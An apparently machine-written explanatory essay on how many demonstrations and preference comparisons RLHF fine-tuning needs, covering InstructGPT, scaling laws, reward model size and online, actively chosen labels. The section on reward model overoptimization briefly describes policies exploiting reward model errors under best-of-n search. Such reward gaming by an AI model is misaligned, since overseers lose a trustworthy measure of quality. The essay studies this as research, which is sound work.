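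Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data for a 7B model and had ChatGPT grade its responses for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference. Removing the quality filters lowered the score by half a point, and replacing the varied Stack Exchange questions with wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, also lowered it. The plateau is fairly strong evidence against collecting more examples from one source to improve general helpfulness. It doesn't show whether adding new kinds of task would help, and a helpfulness grade could miss gains in accuracy.

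### The claim that fine-tuning adds little

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of demonstrations should be enough.

InstructGPT's behavior in other languages fits this idea. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could write a story in French about a frog traveling to ancient Greece. The demonstrations can hardly have taught it French. The transfer was imperfect, though, and when given the same request in Swedish, it answered mostly in English.

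The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed definition. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it can use the pretrained model:

C(T_δ | θ) = the minimum length of P such that score(P, θ) ≥ δ

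Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's parameters and P the program. The program might contain a prompt, a small training set or a set of parameter changes, all in compressed form. The hypothesis is then that short programs can reach high scores on many tasks that would be very complex without the model.

Before adaptation, the three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 characters of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Following instructions took much more information. All three models needed slightly over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model followed instructions.

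These results support the hypothesis, but we can't calculate from them how many demonstrations are enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the data they used to find it, so a prompt of a few hundred characters can be the best of many candidates drawn from a large dataset. The lengths are also upper limits, because no procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program.

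### Larger models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured how the effects of model size and data combine. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters for translation and summarization, and fitted this formula to the loss on unseen text:

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

X is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large X and D became. The fitted exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as X and D grow, respectively.

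Two models have the same loss when X^α × D^β is the same for both, where X is model size and D is the number of examples. A model ten times larger can match a smaller one with 10^(α/β) times fewer examples. It needs a tenth as many if the exponents are equal, and about a third as many if α is half of β. Zhang and colleagues found that the exponents depend heavily on the task and the training method. When they trained only a small number of added parameters, α was clearly larger than β, so a tenfold larger model needed less than a tenth of the data. Training every parameter, as OpenAI did, generally made the number of examples matter more.

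The formula is unreliable for estimating how much data a 175B model needed. Zhang and colleagues used between 100,000 and 25 million examples when training every parameter for a single well-defined task, and the formula already predicted poorly for some of the 16B models.

LIMA's 7B model could learn from 1,000 examples, but its training was more stable with at least 2,000. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared models from 7B to 70B and found that larger ones consistently did better with the same data and sometimes improved faster as the data grew. A larger model can therefore need fewer examples to reach a given score and still gain more from extra ones. OpenAI trained all three sizes of InstructGPT on the same demonstrations, so its results show neither effect.

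### Style and format

Models learn the form of a response from very few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training sets for two tasks, solving math problems and answering questions that require combining two facts. They then had GPT-4o classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, which is close to the 60 examples that Solaiman and Dennison found for GPT-3.

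Performance on other narrow tasks levels off almost as early. In *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of finding themes in qualitative text, models improved most between 100 and 300 examples, and little between 300 and 900. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports that Qwen-3-8B got most of its improvement at an information-extraction task from 10% to 25% of the training data. With a quarter of the data, it was competitive with a 35B model without this training.

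The number of demonstrations a general assistant needs depends on how many formats and subjects it must handle. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) finds that the range of meanings in a dataset and the amount of information in its examples together predict a fine-tuned model's loss well. Enlarging the dataset doesn't guarantee an improvement, which is consistent with the failure of FLAN and T0. Writing many examples for a single few-shot instruction is therefore a poor use of labelers' time.

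### Factual knowledge

Fine-tuning on general demonstrations adds little factual knowledge to a model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better, evidently because they rewarded confident, well-organized responses without noticing the errors. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. Performance improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

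Finetuning helped more when the data resembled the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, a test about facts in Wikipedia. Training on these substantially raised the models' accuracy on that test. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer such questions, so it doesn't prove that the models learned thousands of new facts.

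Raghavendra and colleagues tested new facts more directly, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining cutoff. They asked a simple question about each event and a harder one that required an additional fact, such as the name of the father of the artist with Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023.

| Model and training | Simple questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8% | 12% |
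| Base model, fine-tuned on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Model already trained to combine facts | 32% | 27% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on the events | 81% | 55% |
| The same model, given the event in the prompt instead | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning can therefore teach facts, contrary to the strictest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The simple questions overstate the effect, because the models had trained on those same questions. The harder questions are better evidence, and on those, putting the event in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Teaching facts through fine-tuning also requires an example for each fact, so no fixed number of demonstrations could be enough. A developer who wants a model to know more would usually do better to choose a stronger base model or put the information in the prompt.

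### Reasoning

The strongest case for collecting more demonstrations comes from reasoning tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and combining facts. They found that scores followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score and D is the number of examples. If b were 5, doubling the data would multiply the score by about 1.15, and a tenfold increase would multiply it by about 1.58. The law must break down eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, but the models had not clearly leveled off within the range tested. The pattern was less regular for instruction following, the task closest to InstructGPT's. The research was done at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits from the finding that more data helps.

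The type of example also mattered. Llama 3 8B solved 46.5% of GSM8K's problems after training on 1,000 mathematics examples, but only 14.7% after training on LIMA's 1,000. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's responses to the same problems better 84% of the time, apparently because they sounded more like a chatbot's. A developer relying on a preference test could therefore have stopped collecting data while the model was still getting most of the problems wrong.

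Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the later gains come from better reasoning rather than better formatting. The evidence supports this conclusion, since reasoning errors kept falling after formatting errors had leveled off. They also point out that total mistakes correlated slightly more strongly with reasoning errors than with formatting errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in mathematics), but that difference means little because it rests on only four amounts of training data.

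Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the superficial alignment hypothesis does not have to mean that a few examples bring a model to its best possible score. In their experiments, a 151-kilobyte program brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. A model can get most of the way to its best score with little information, even if the last few points require far more. The two papers disagree mainly about what to call superficial.

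Newer models may need even fewer reasoning examples. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports success with as few as 10 in extreme cases, and worse results in some cases when more were added. The quality and structure of the worked solutions seem to matter more than their number. This is likely because recent base models have already learned a good deal of reasoning in pretraining, so a few detailed solutions are enough to bring it out. The same 10 examples might have done very little for GPT-3.

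InstructGPT's demonstrations were poorly suited to teaching reasoning. The median response to a labeler-written prompt had 18 tokens, which leaves almost no room to work through a problem. Replacing some of these responses with complete worked solutions would probably have improved the model's reasoning more than doubling the number of short responses.

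## How the need for comparisons changes with dataset and model size

Ouyang and colleagues used one 6B reward model and one set of rankings for all three sizes of InstructGPT, so their results don't show how well that reward model would have done with half the rankings, or whether a larger reward model would have needed fewer.

OpenAI chose a 6B reward model because 175B reward models were less stable to train, though they could reach a lower validation loss. The reward model was also the starting point for PPO's value function, a separate model that estimates how much reward a partly written response will earn, so instability could have caused problems in both. Running both at 175B would also have greatly increased the compute for the last stage, especially for the 1.3B policy. In early tests, the 6B reward model produced policies that were just as good.

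OpenAI varied both the amount of data and the size of the reward model in two projects before InstructGPT, and other groups have done so since.

### Trading comparisons for parameters

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the 2020 project on Reddit posts, the researchers trained seven reward models, with between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their 64,832 comparisons. They then measured how often each model picked the summary that a labeler had preferred, using comparisons kept out of training. Doubling the number of comparisons raised this accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 1.8. Within the range tested, that gives roughly

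accuracy ≈ c + 1.1 log₂ D + 1.8 log₂ N

where D is the number of comparisons, N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling N has the same effect as multiplying D by 2^(1.8/1.1), or about 3.1. A team with 10,000 comparisons and a 3B reward model could either collect another 21,000 comparisons or switch to a 6B model, and expect about the same accuracy. Over the whole experiment, the eightfold increase in data was worth about 3 points and the 80-fold increase in model size about 11.

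The slope for model size was similar on news articles, which the reward models had not trained on. The 1.3B model agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 66.5%, a gap of 4.1 points, close to the 4.3 that the formula predicts. The larger model was also better at detecting small differences. When labelers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the 1.3B model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the 6.7B model 82.8%, while other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But the 6.7B model was still biased toward longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, it scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred that version 76.4% of the time.

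The formula can't hold far outside the tested range, because accuracy can't rise forever. Under the formula, going from 13B to 175B parameters would add almost 7 points, but the 6.7B model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single person. Labelers agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time on the news summaries, so there may not have been 7 points left to gain. The slopes also come from a single task with very short responses.

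A year later, a similar experiment on a different task produced the opposite order. *WebGPT* used about 6,000 demonstrations and 16,000 training comparisons, with base models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. To keep costs down, the researchers scored the policies' answers with a separate 175B reward model. A one-point difference in score means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

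| What doubles | Effect in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Effect in *WebGPT* |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Reward model accuracy +1.1 points | Reward model accuracy +1.8 points |
| Reward model parameters | Reward model accuracy +1.8 points | Reward model accuracy +0.4 points |
| Demonstrations | Not reported | Policy score +0.13 |
| Policy parameters | Not reported | Policy score +0.09 |

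For *WebGPT*'s reward models, doubling the parameters was worth only 17% more comparisons, instead of three times as many. Matching the gain from doubling the comparisons would have taken a reward model about 23 times larger. Doubling the demonstrations also helped more than doubling the size of the policy, which was worth about 60% more demonstrations. The gains were small in both cases. A score difference of 0.13 means people would prefer the better policy's answer about 53% of the time.

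The reversal most likely arose because the two projects covered different ranges. *WebGPT* had fewer comparisons and much larger models, so it was probably limited more by data than by model size. Its trends for model size were also noisier. The tasks differed too, and judging a referenced answer to an open question takes different skills from judging a one-sentence summary. A new project would therefore have to measure its own trade-off between comparisons and parameters.

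Even so, at both rates, enlarging the reward model would probably have been cheaper than collecting more labels for a project like InstructGPT. At the 2020 rate, doubling OpenAI's reward model to 12B parameters would have improved its accuracy about as much as 70,000 more rankings, which would cost $210,000 to $630,000 at the $3 to $9 per ranking estimated earlier. At *WebGPT*'s rate, it would have matched about 5,500 rankings, or $17,000 to $50,000. The extra compute would probably have cost less than $1,000 at the prices assumed for GPT-3's training. But these savings depend on a more accurate reward model producing a better policy, and OpenAI's early tests with 6B and 175B reward models suggest that it doesn't always.

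### The first few thousand comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, came closest to running the missing InstructGPT experiment. They used GPT-3 models fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, with broadly similar prompts. Human labels were too expensive for so many tests, so they used InstructGPT's own 6B reward model to score pairs of responses from the policy and always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They made 100,000 of these simulated labels, kept 10,000 for validation, and trained new reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on various amounts of the rest.

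With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than a model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, which has a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons | 1 | 0.655 |

The second and third rows use the same number of training steps, so the improvement came from new comparisons rather than longer training. Past the threshold, every model improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, but Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other internal OpenAI findings and may be specific to their setup.

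Each of InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings contained at least one comparison, so OpenAI had more than 16 times the threshold. The margin with human labels was probably smaller, because people are less consistent than a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response. A project that trained a reward model from scratch this way with only 1,000 or 2,000 human comparisons would still be taking a serious risk.

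Gao and colleagues also measured how more comparisons affect the policy. Besides PPO, they used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. In one example, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, a small reward model selected "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. With n = 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90. The judge scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34, so the larger search had found a response that exploited the small model's errors.

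Results for single questions are erratic, but the average follows a regular curve. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the judge's score rises, reaches a peak and then falls, while the trained reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured the movement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. For best-of-n sampling, the judge's score fits

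R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The score peaks at α²/(4β). More comparisons raised the peak and reduced the later decline, but α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model, so the researchers proposed no formula for the number of comparisons.

There is weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss hold up about equally well when a policy is optimized against them, whether they reached that loss through more data or more parameters. If that is right, the trade-offs between data and parameters from the earlier projects apply to the quality of the policy as well as to the accuracy of the reward model.

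### More prompts and larger policies

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) concluded that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. The weak returns came from the last stage of training, which uses prompts without human labels, so they don't show that more preference data doesn't help. The researchers, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, collected more than 200,000 prompts and trained a 9B policy on them. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then nearly stopped improving, although its reward kept rising. The equivalent data for InstructGPT is its 31,144 PPO prompts, so a larger set of them might have added little.

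*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, in a test of one method for selecting PPO prompts, increasing the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy noticeably worse. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

Hou and colleagues found that reward models got better at selecting solutions to mathematics problems when trained on more questions or more solutions per question. For a dataset of a given size, having more questions helped more than having more solutions per question. In one experiment, they used 11,000 questions and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40, all labeled as correct or incorrect. In another, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions from an eighth of the set to all of it. Each model then selected the best of 4 or 64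 solutions to new problems.

If this result carries over from mathematics to InstructGPT, whose labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, OpenAI would have got more from the same number of judged responses by spreading them over more prompts. But labelers need time to read each new prompt, which isn't a concern when a program checks the answers, so ranking more responses per prompt may still have been the better use of 20,000 hours of labeling.

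A larger reward model had mixed effects. The table gives the policy's average score on five tests, mostly of reasoning and knowledge. The supervised model averaged 50.7 before PPO.

| Responses per prompt in PPO | With a 9B reward model | With a 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

On AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of general helpfulness, the policies trained with the smaller reward model clearly did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model had fitted noise in the human preferences. InstructGPT's task was closer to AlignBench than to mathematics, so OpenAI's choice of a 6B reward model looks more reasonable.

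Larger policies benefited less from a given reward model. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 points for a 200B policy. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with simulated labels. Their 6B policy started out better than their 1.2B policy and gained less. But the judge's score peaked after both policies had moved almost the same distance, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner. On this evidence, OpenAI didn't need more comparisons to train the 175B InstructGPT safely than the 1.3B version, but it would probably have needed a better reward model to improve the larger policy by as much. This conclusion is tentative because Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

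### Fifteen million pairs from votes

Meta paid people for about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate as the data grew. Paying for ten times as many would be very expensive. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead paired answers to the same Stack Exchange question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on these pairs for a single pass and tested them on 12 other sets of comparisons, where the results depended on what the test required.

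Some tests check whether a model can tell a good response from one that reads well but is off-topic, incomplete or factually wrong. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more data for models of every size.

The benefit of data for recognizing correct answers in mathematics, programming and factual knowledge depended on model size. The 1.5B model improved on none of the six tests. The 7B model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72B model improved on all six.

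More data did not reduce the models' loss in predicting the subjective preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena, trained annotators or GPT-4. In some cases the loss rose. The 72B model was no better than the 7B model.

The last result matters most for InstructGPT, whose labelers mainly judged which response was more helpful. Wang and colleagues attribute part of it to style. Early in training, the reward models relied heavily on length, choosing correctly about 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more data, they improved on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and relied less on length and formatting. Some of the judges in the subjective tests still favored long, heavily formatted responses, so reward models without this bias matched their choices less often. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style,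 the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective data, but more training data still didn't help. They suspect that the voters and the judges also differed in ways the study did not measure.

Training on the votes still helped reward models that were then fine-tuned on a smaller set of comparisons. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B reward models on three public datasets, with and without first training them on the votes, and measured how often the models agreed with Chatbot Arena users after adjusting for style.

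| Fine-tuning data | Without the votes | With the votes first |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 comparisons | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 comparisons | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 comparisons | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Without the votes, training on 100,000 comparisons instead of 7,000 made almost no difference, but training on 800,000 raised the score by about three points. Training on the votes first added nearly two points with each of the smaller datasets and less than one with the largest. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, since HelpSteer2 comes from carefully supervised annotators. But a team in 2026 that can start from a reward model already trained on public preferences may need only a few thousand good comparisons, where OpenAI would have needed far more in 2021.

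### A formula for the value of more comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the formula that Gao and colleagues had lacked. They found that the improvement in reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, holds the policy back.

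In a simplified picture, every possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them is no better on average than choosing at random. At best, the policy can pick the highest-reward response among the 2M, and the highest of m random draws from a bell curve is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. This limit grows very slowly, from 3.0σ for 100 responses to 4.3σ for 10,000.

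The limit on movement has a similar effect. Picking the best of n responses moves the policy by a KL divergence of log n − 1 + 1/n, so a limit of K allows a search through a number of responses that grows roughly as e^K. The gain is then at most σ√(2K). Putting the two limits together gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is small, most comparisons teach the reward model nothing about the prompt at hand.

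Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable dataset can achieve a gain of the same form, within a constant factor, even if the labels are noisy. One such dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which is enough to rank them all. The result implies that a developer should let the policy move farther as the data grow, but only in proportion to log M. Moving less leaves some of the possible gain unused, while moving more risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

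To test the formula, the researchers used a 70B reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 simulated labels. Each reward model then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gain it reached. They fitted four curves to the results for the smallest model:

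| Curve for the gain | R² |
|---|---|
| a + b√(log M) | 0.992 |
| a + b log M | 0.990 |
| a + b√M | 0.803 |
| a + bM | 0.571 |

R² is the share of the variation a curve explains. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this model they hardly distinguish the first curve from the second. With the two larger models and clean labels, the predicted curve fitted significantly better than the others. Adding noise reversed about a third of the labels and lowered R² to about 0.95 or 0.96. This was a severe test, because two labelers with that much noise would agree at most 66% of the time, compared with 72.6% for InstructGPT's labelers.

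The formula makes extra comparisons look like poor value. If a is zero, going from 33,000 comparisons to 330,000 multiplies the gain by

√(log 330,000 / log 33,000) = √(12.71 / 10.40) ≈ 1.105

so ten times as much data improves the gain by about 10%. By the same calculation, cutting 33,000 comparisons to 3,300 would preserve 88% of it.

Those percentages probably understate the value of data, because the fitted curves include the constant a. With a at zero, 2,000 comparisons would provide 85% of the gain from 33,000, but Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on 2,000 were close to useless. If the gain instead starts from zero at 2,000 comparisons and follows the same curve from there, going from 33,000 to 330,000 increases it by 72%. The reward models in the 2026 experiment started from much more capable base models than GPT-3, so their threshold was probably lower. For InstructGPT,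 the increase plausibly lies between 10% and 72%, too wide a range to determine whether OpenAI should have collected more comparisons.

The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the improvement may reflect a greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. The datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, compared with InstructGPT's 33,207. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human labels or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

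### Why the findings differ

These studies measured different things, and most of the apparent conflict between them comes from that.

| Study | Source of the labels | Measure | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers | Reward model accuracy | +1.1 points per doubling |
| *WebGPT* | Labelers | Reward model accuracy | +1.8 points per doubling |
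| Gao and colleagues | A 6B reward model | Loss, and the policy's true reward | Little below 2,000, then steady improvement |
| Hou and colleagues | Correctness of solutions | Quality of selected solutions | Improvement, mainly from new questions |
| Wang and colleagues | Votes | Loss on other people's comparisons | Improvement except on subjective preferences |
| Aouad and colleagues | A 70B reward model | True reward of selected responses | Growth as √(log M) |

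A constant gain per doubling means growth proportional to log M, which fitted the 2026 results almost as well as the predicted curve. The results of the two studies with human labels therefore match the formula's general shape, and they suggest a similar order of magnitude. InstructGPT's reward model was right 72.4% of the time, or 22.4 points better than guessing. At the slopes measured in 2020 and 2021, ten times as many rankings would add 3.7 to 6 points, which is 16% to 27% of that advantage. This is within the 10% to 72% range for the policy's gain, although accuracy and reward are not interchangeable. The estimate applies equally to rankings and pairs, because ten times as many rankings produce ten times as many pairs if the mix of ranking lengths stays the same.

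Simulated labels all come from a single fixed judge, so a reward model trained on them is more likely to keep improving as labels are added. Human labelers disagree, which limits how accurate a reward model can become. For InstructGPT, that limit was somewhere between 73% and 84%. If it was near 73%, more rankings would have barely improved accuracy, regardless of what the formulas predict.

The results for subjective preferences in *WorldPM* were flat for a different reason. As the data grew, the reward models kept improving at predicting Stack Exchange votes but stopped improving at predicting the choices of other people, who wanted somewhat different things. OpenAI took its training and validation rankings from the same labelers, so it would not have had this problem in the same form. A larger dataset would have made InstructGPT's reward model better at predicting the preferences of those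 40 labelers, but not necessarily those of OpenAI's customers.

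## How the way of collecting comparisons changes the number needed

The value of a comparison depends partly on which responses people compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the results of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000, mainly by updating the models continually and choosing more informative responses to compare. Its labels were simulated, but the result suggests that some projects like InstructGPT could use fewer than 33,000 ranked prompts.

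### Offline, periodic and online collection

In offline collection, people judge responses from the starting policy, and training begins once they have finished. In periodic collection, the developer trains a new policy after each round of judgments and uses it to write the responses for the next round. In online collection, the reward model and the policy both change after every small batch. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested all three with batches of 64 comparisons.

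| Method | Source of the responses | Policies used over 200,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | 1 |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 comparisons | 8 |
| Online | The current policy, updated every 64 comparisons | 3,125 |

Judgments of an old policy's responses lose value because the new policy writes different ones. Suppose the starting policy often answers the question about why the sea is salty with a list of more questions. Comparisons of its responses teach the reward model to score these lists low. After some training, the policy stops writing them, and its responses differ mainly in whether a ten-year-old could follow them. The old comparisons are still correct, but they contain little information about that difference. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* calls such a reward model "stale".

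InstructGPT falls between offline and periodic collection. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeatedly collect comparisons on the best current policy and train new models on them, but only a minority of their own comparisons came from PPO models. They don't give the exact share or the number of rounds. The penalty for moving away from the supervised model probably kept the older comparisons useful for longer, since it limited how much the final policy's responses could change.

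### Online collection for GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues had tested online collection with GPT-2 three years earlier, spreading the labeling over 2 million training episodes. The number of labels required before episode n was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N is the final total. Under this schedule, labelers supplied three-quarters of the remaining labels in the first half of training. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time on all the labels so far. They then compared the result with a policy trained offline on the same number of labels.

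| Task | Labels for each policy | Share of comparisons won by the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive style | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive style | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries instead of 64% and doesn't explain the difference. The 64% figure is safer to use because it appears with the full results.

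Online collection helped with summaries but made no clear difference to style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed so little data that the method hardly mattered. The summary results are uncertain because chance differences between training runs were large. For example, the online Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with the one trained on 30,000. Both policies in each test were trained on the same number of labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels online collection could save.

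The online system was also hard to run. A bug in any part could stop the whole process, and the researchers often discovered bad labeling only after training had finished. The labelers favored summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, which are easy to check for accuracy. The news model trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended collecting labels in batches, with the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Meta similarly collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches.

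### Choosing the most informative pair

Asghari and colleagues combined online collection with a way of choosing which responses to compare. They started with a 9B Gemma model, from Google's family of open models, that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They used 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks. For each batch of 64 prompts, the procedure is as follows:

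1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other in each pair.
3. The program selects the pair for which the 100 predictions vary most and sends it to the judge.
4. The judge's choices update the reward model and the ensemble.
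5. The reward model's scores update the policy, which then writes the responses for the next batch.

The networks in the ensemble start with different random parameters. Training on comparisons makes their predictions converge for the kinds of response included in those comparisons, but their predictions for other kinds still differ. The variance of their predictions for a pair therefore measures how much the reward model still has to learn about it.

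In one of the paper's prompts, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The table uses two pairs of responses from that example and adds a third. The predictions are invented.

| Pair | Predictions that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." | All 50% | 0 |
| "Positive." and a string of random letters | All 95% | 0 |
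| "positive" and "Neutral." | Half 10%, half 90% | 0.16 |

The program would choose the last pair. The first is a close call only because the two responses mean the same thing, so the judge's choice would teach the reward model almost nothing. Random selection would use many judgments on pairs like the first two.

Earlier online methods had another problem, which was that the policy's performance collapsed after a certain amount of training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the training signal. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the signal is

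p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive number. Suppose p is 0.7. Without ε, training pushes the probability of the better response up with a strength of 0.2 and pushes the other down just as hard. If ε is 0.01, the upward push becomes 0.21 and the downward push 0.19. This slight preference for reinforcing responses over suppressing them was enough to keep training stable without a lower learning rate.

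### The tenfold and thousandfold gains

The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to win against the starting policy as often as offline training did with 200,000. This measured tenfold saving comes from the whole procedure, including the continual updates and more stable training, and only partly from selecting better pairs. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier studies of active selection, which used narrower sets of prompts, at two- to fivefold.

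The paper's other headline figure, a thousandfold saving at 1 million choices, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted the win rate of each method with a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. They then calculated that offline training would need a billion choices to match the new method's result with a million. That is 5,000 times as many as they used in the offline experiment.

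Small errors in the curves could change this projection a lot. If the new method's exponent b is r times the offline method's, the saving grows in proportion to n^(r−1). The saving rises from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million if r is about 2.2, but it would reach only about 230 if r were 1.8. The curves also assume that both methods' win rates approach 100%, which is unlikely when many prompts have a short correct answer that the starting policy already gives.

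A reward model made the choices in this experiment instead of people. Google had trained it on real human feedback, and it was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the 9B Gemma. It scored both responses, converted the scores into a probability of choosing each, and picked one at random using those probabilities. The choices were therefore noisy, but like other simulated labels they reflected one fixed set of preferences. With human labelers, an ensemble may keep selecting pairs on which people disagree. The same reward model also measured the final win rates, so the test wouldn't have detected a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

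Labeling speed may be less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. If 40 labelers took five minutes per comparison, they could finish a batch of 64 in about ten minutes and 20,000 comparisons in about 52 hours, plus time to update the models. Quality control would be harder, because a careless labeler's choices would affect the policy before anyone could review them. Other groups would also struggle to repeat the experiment, since Asghari and colleagues deliberately left out some of the necessary details.

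### Online collection can still waste labels

Comparisons collected on the current policy may not be useful. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examines methods that encourage a policy to try responses whose reward is uncertain, and proves that some of them can collect the wrong comparisons for an extremely long time.

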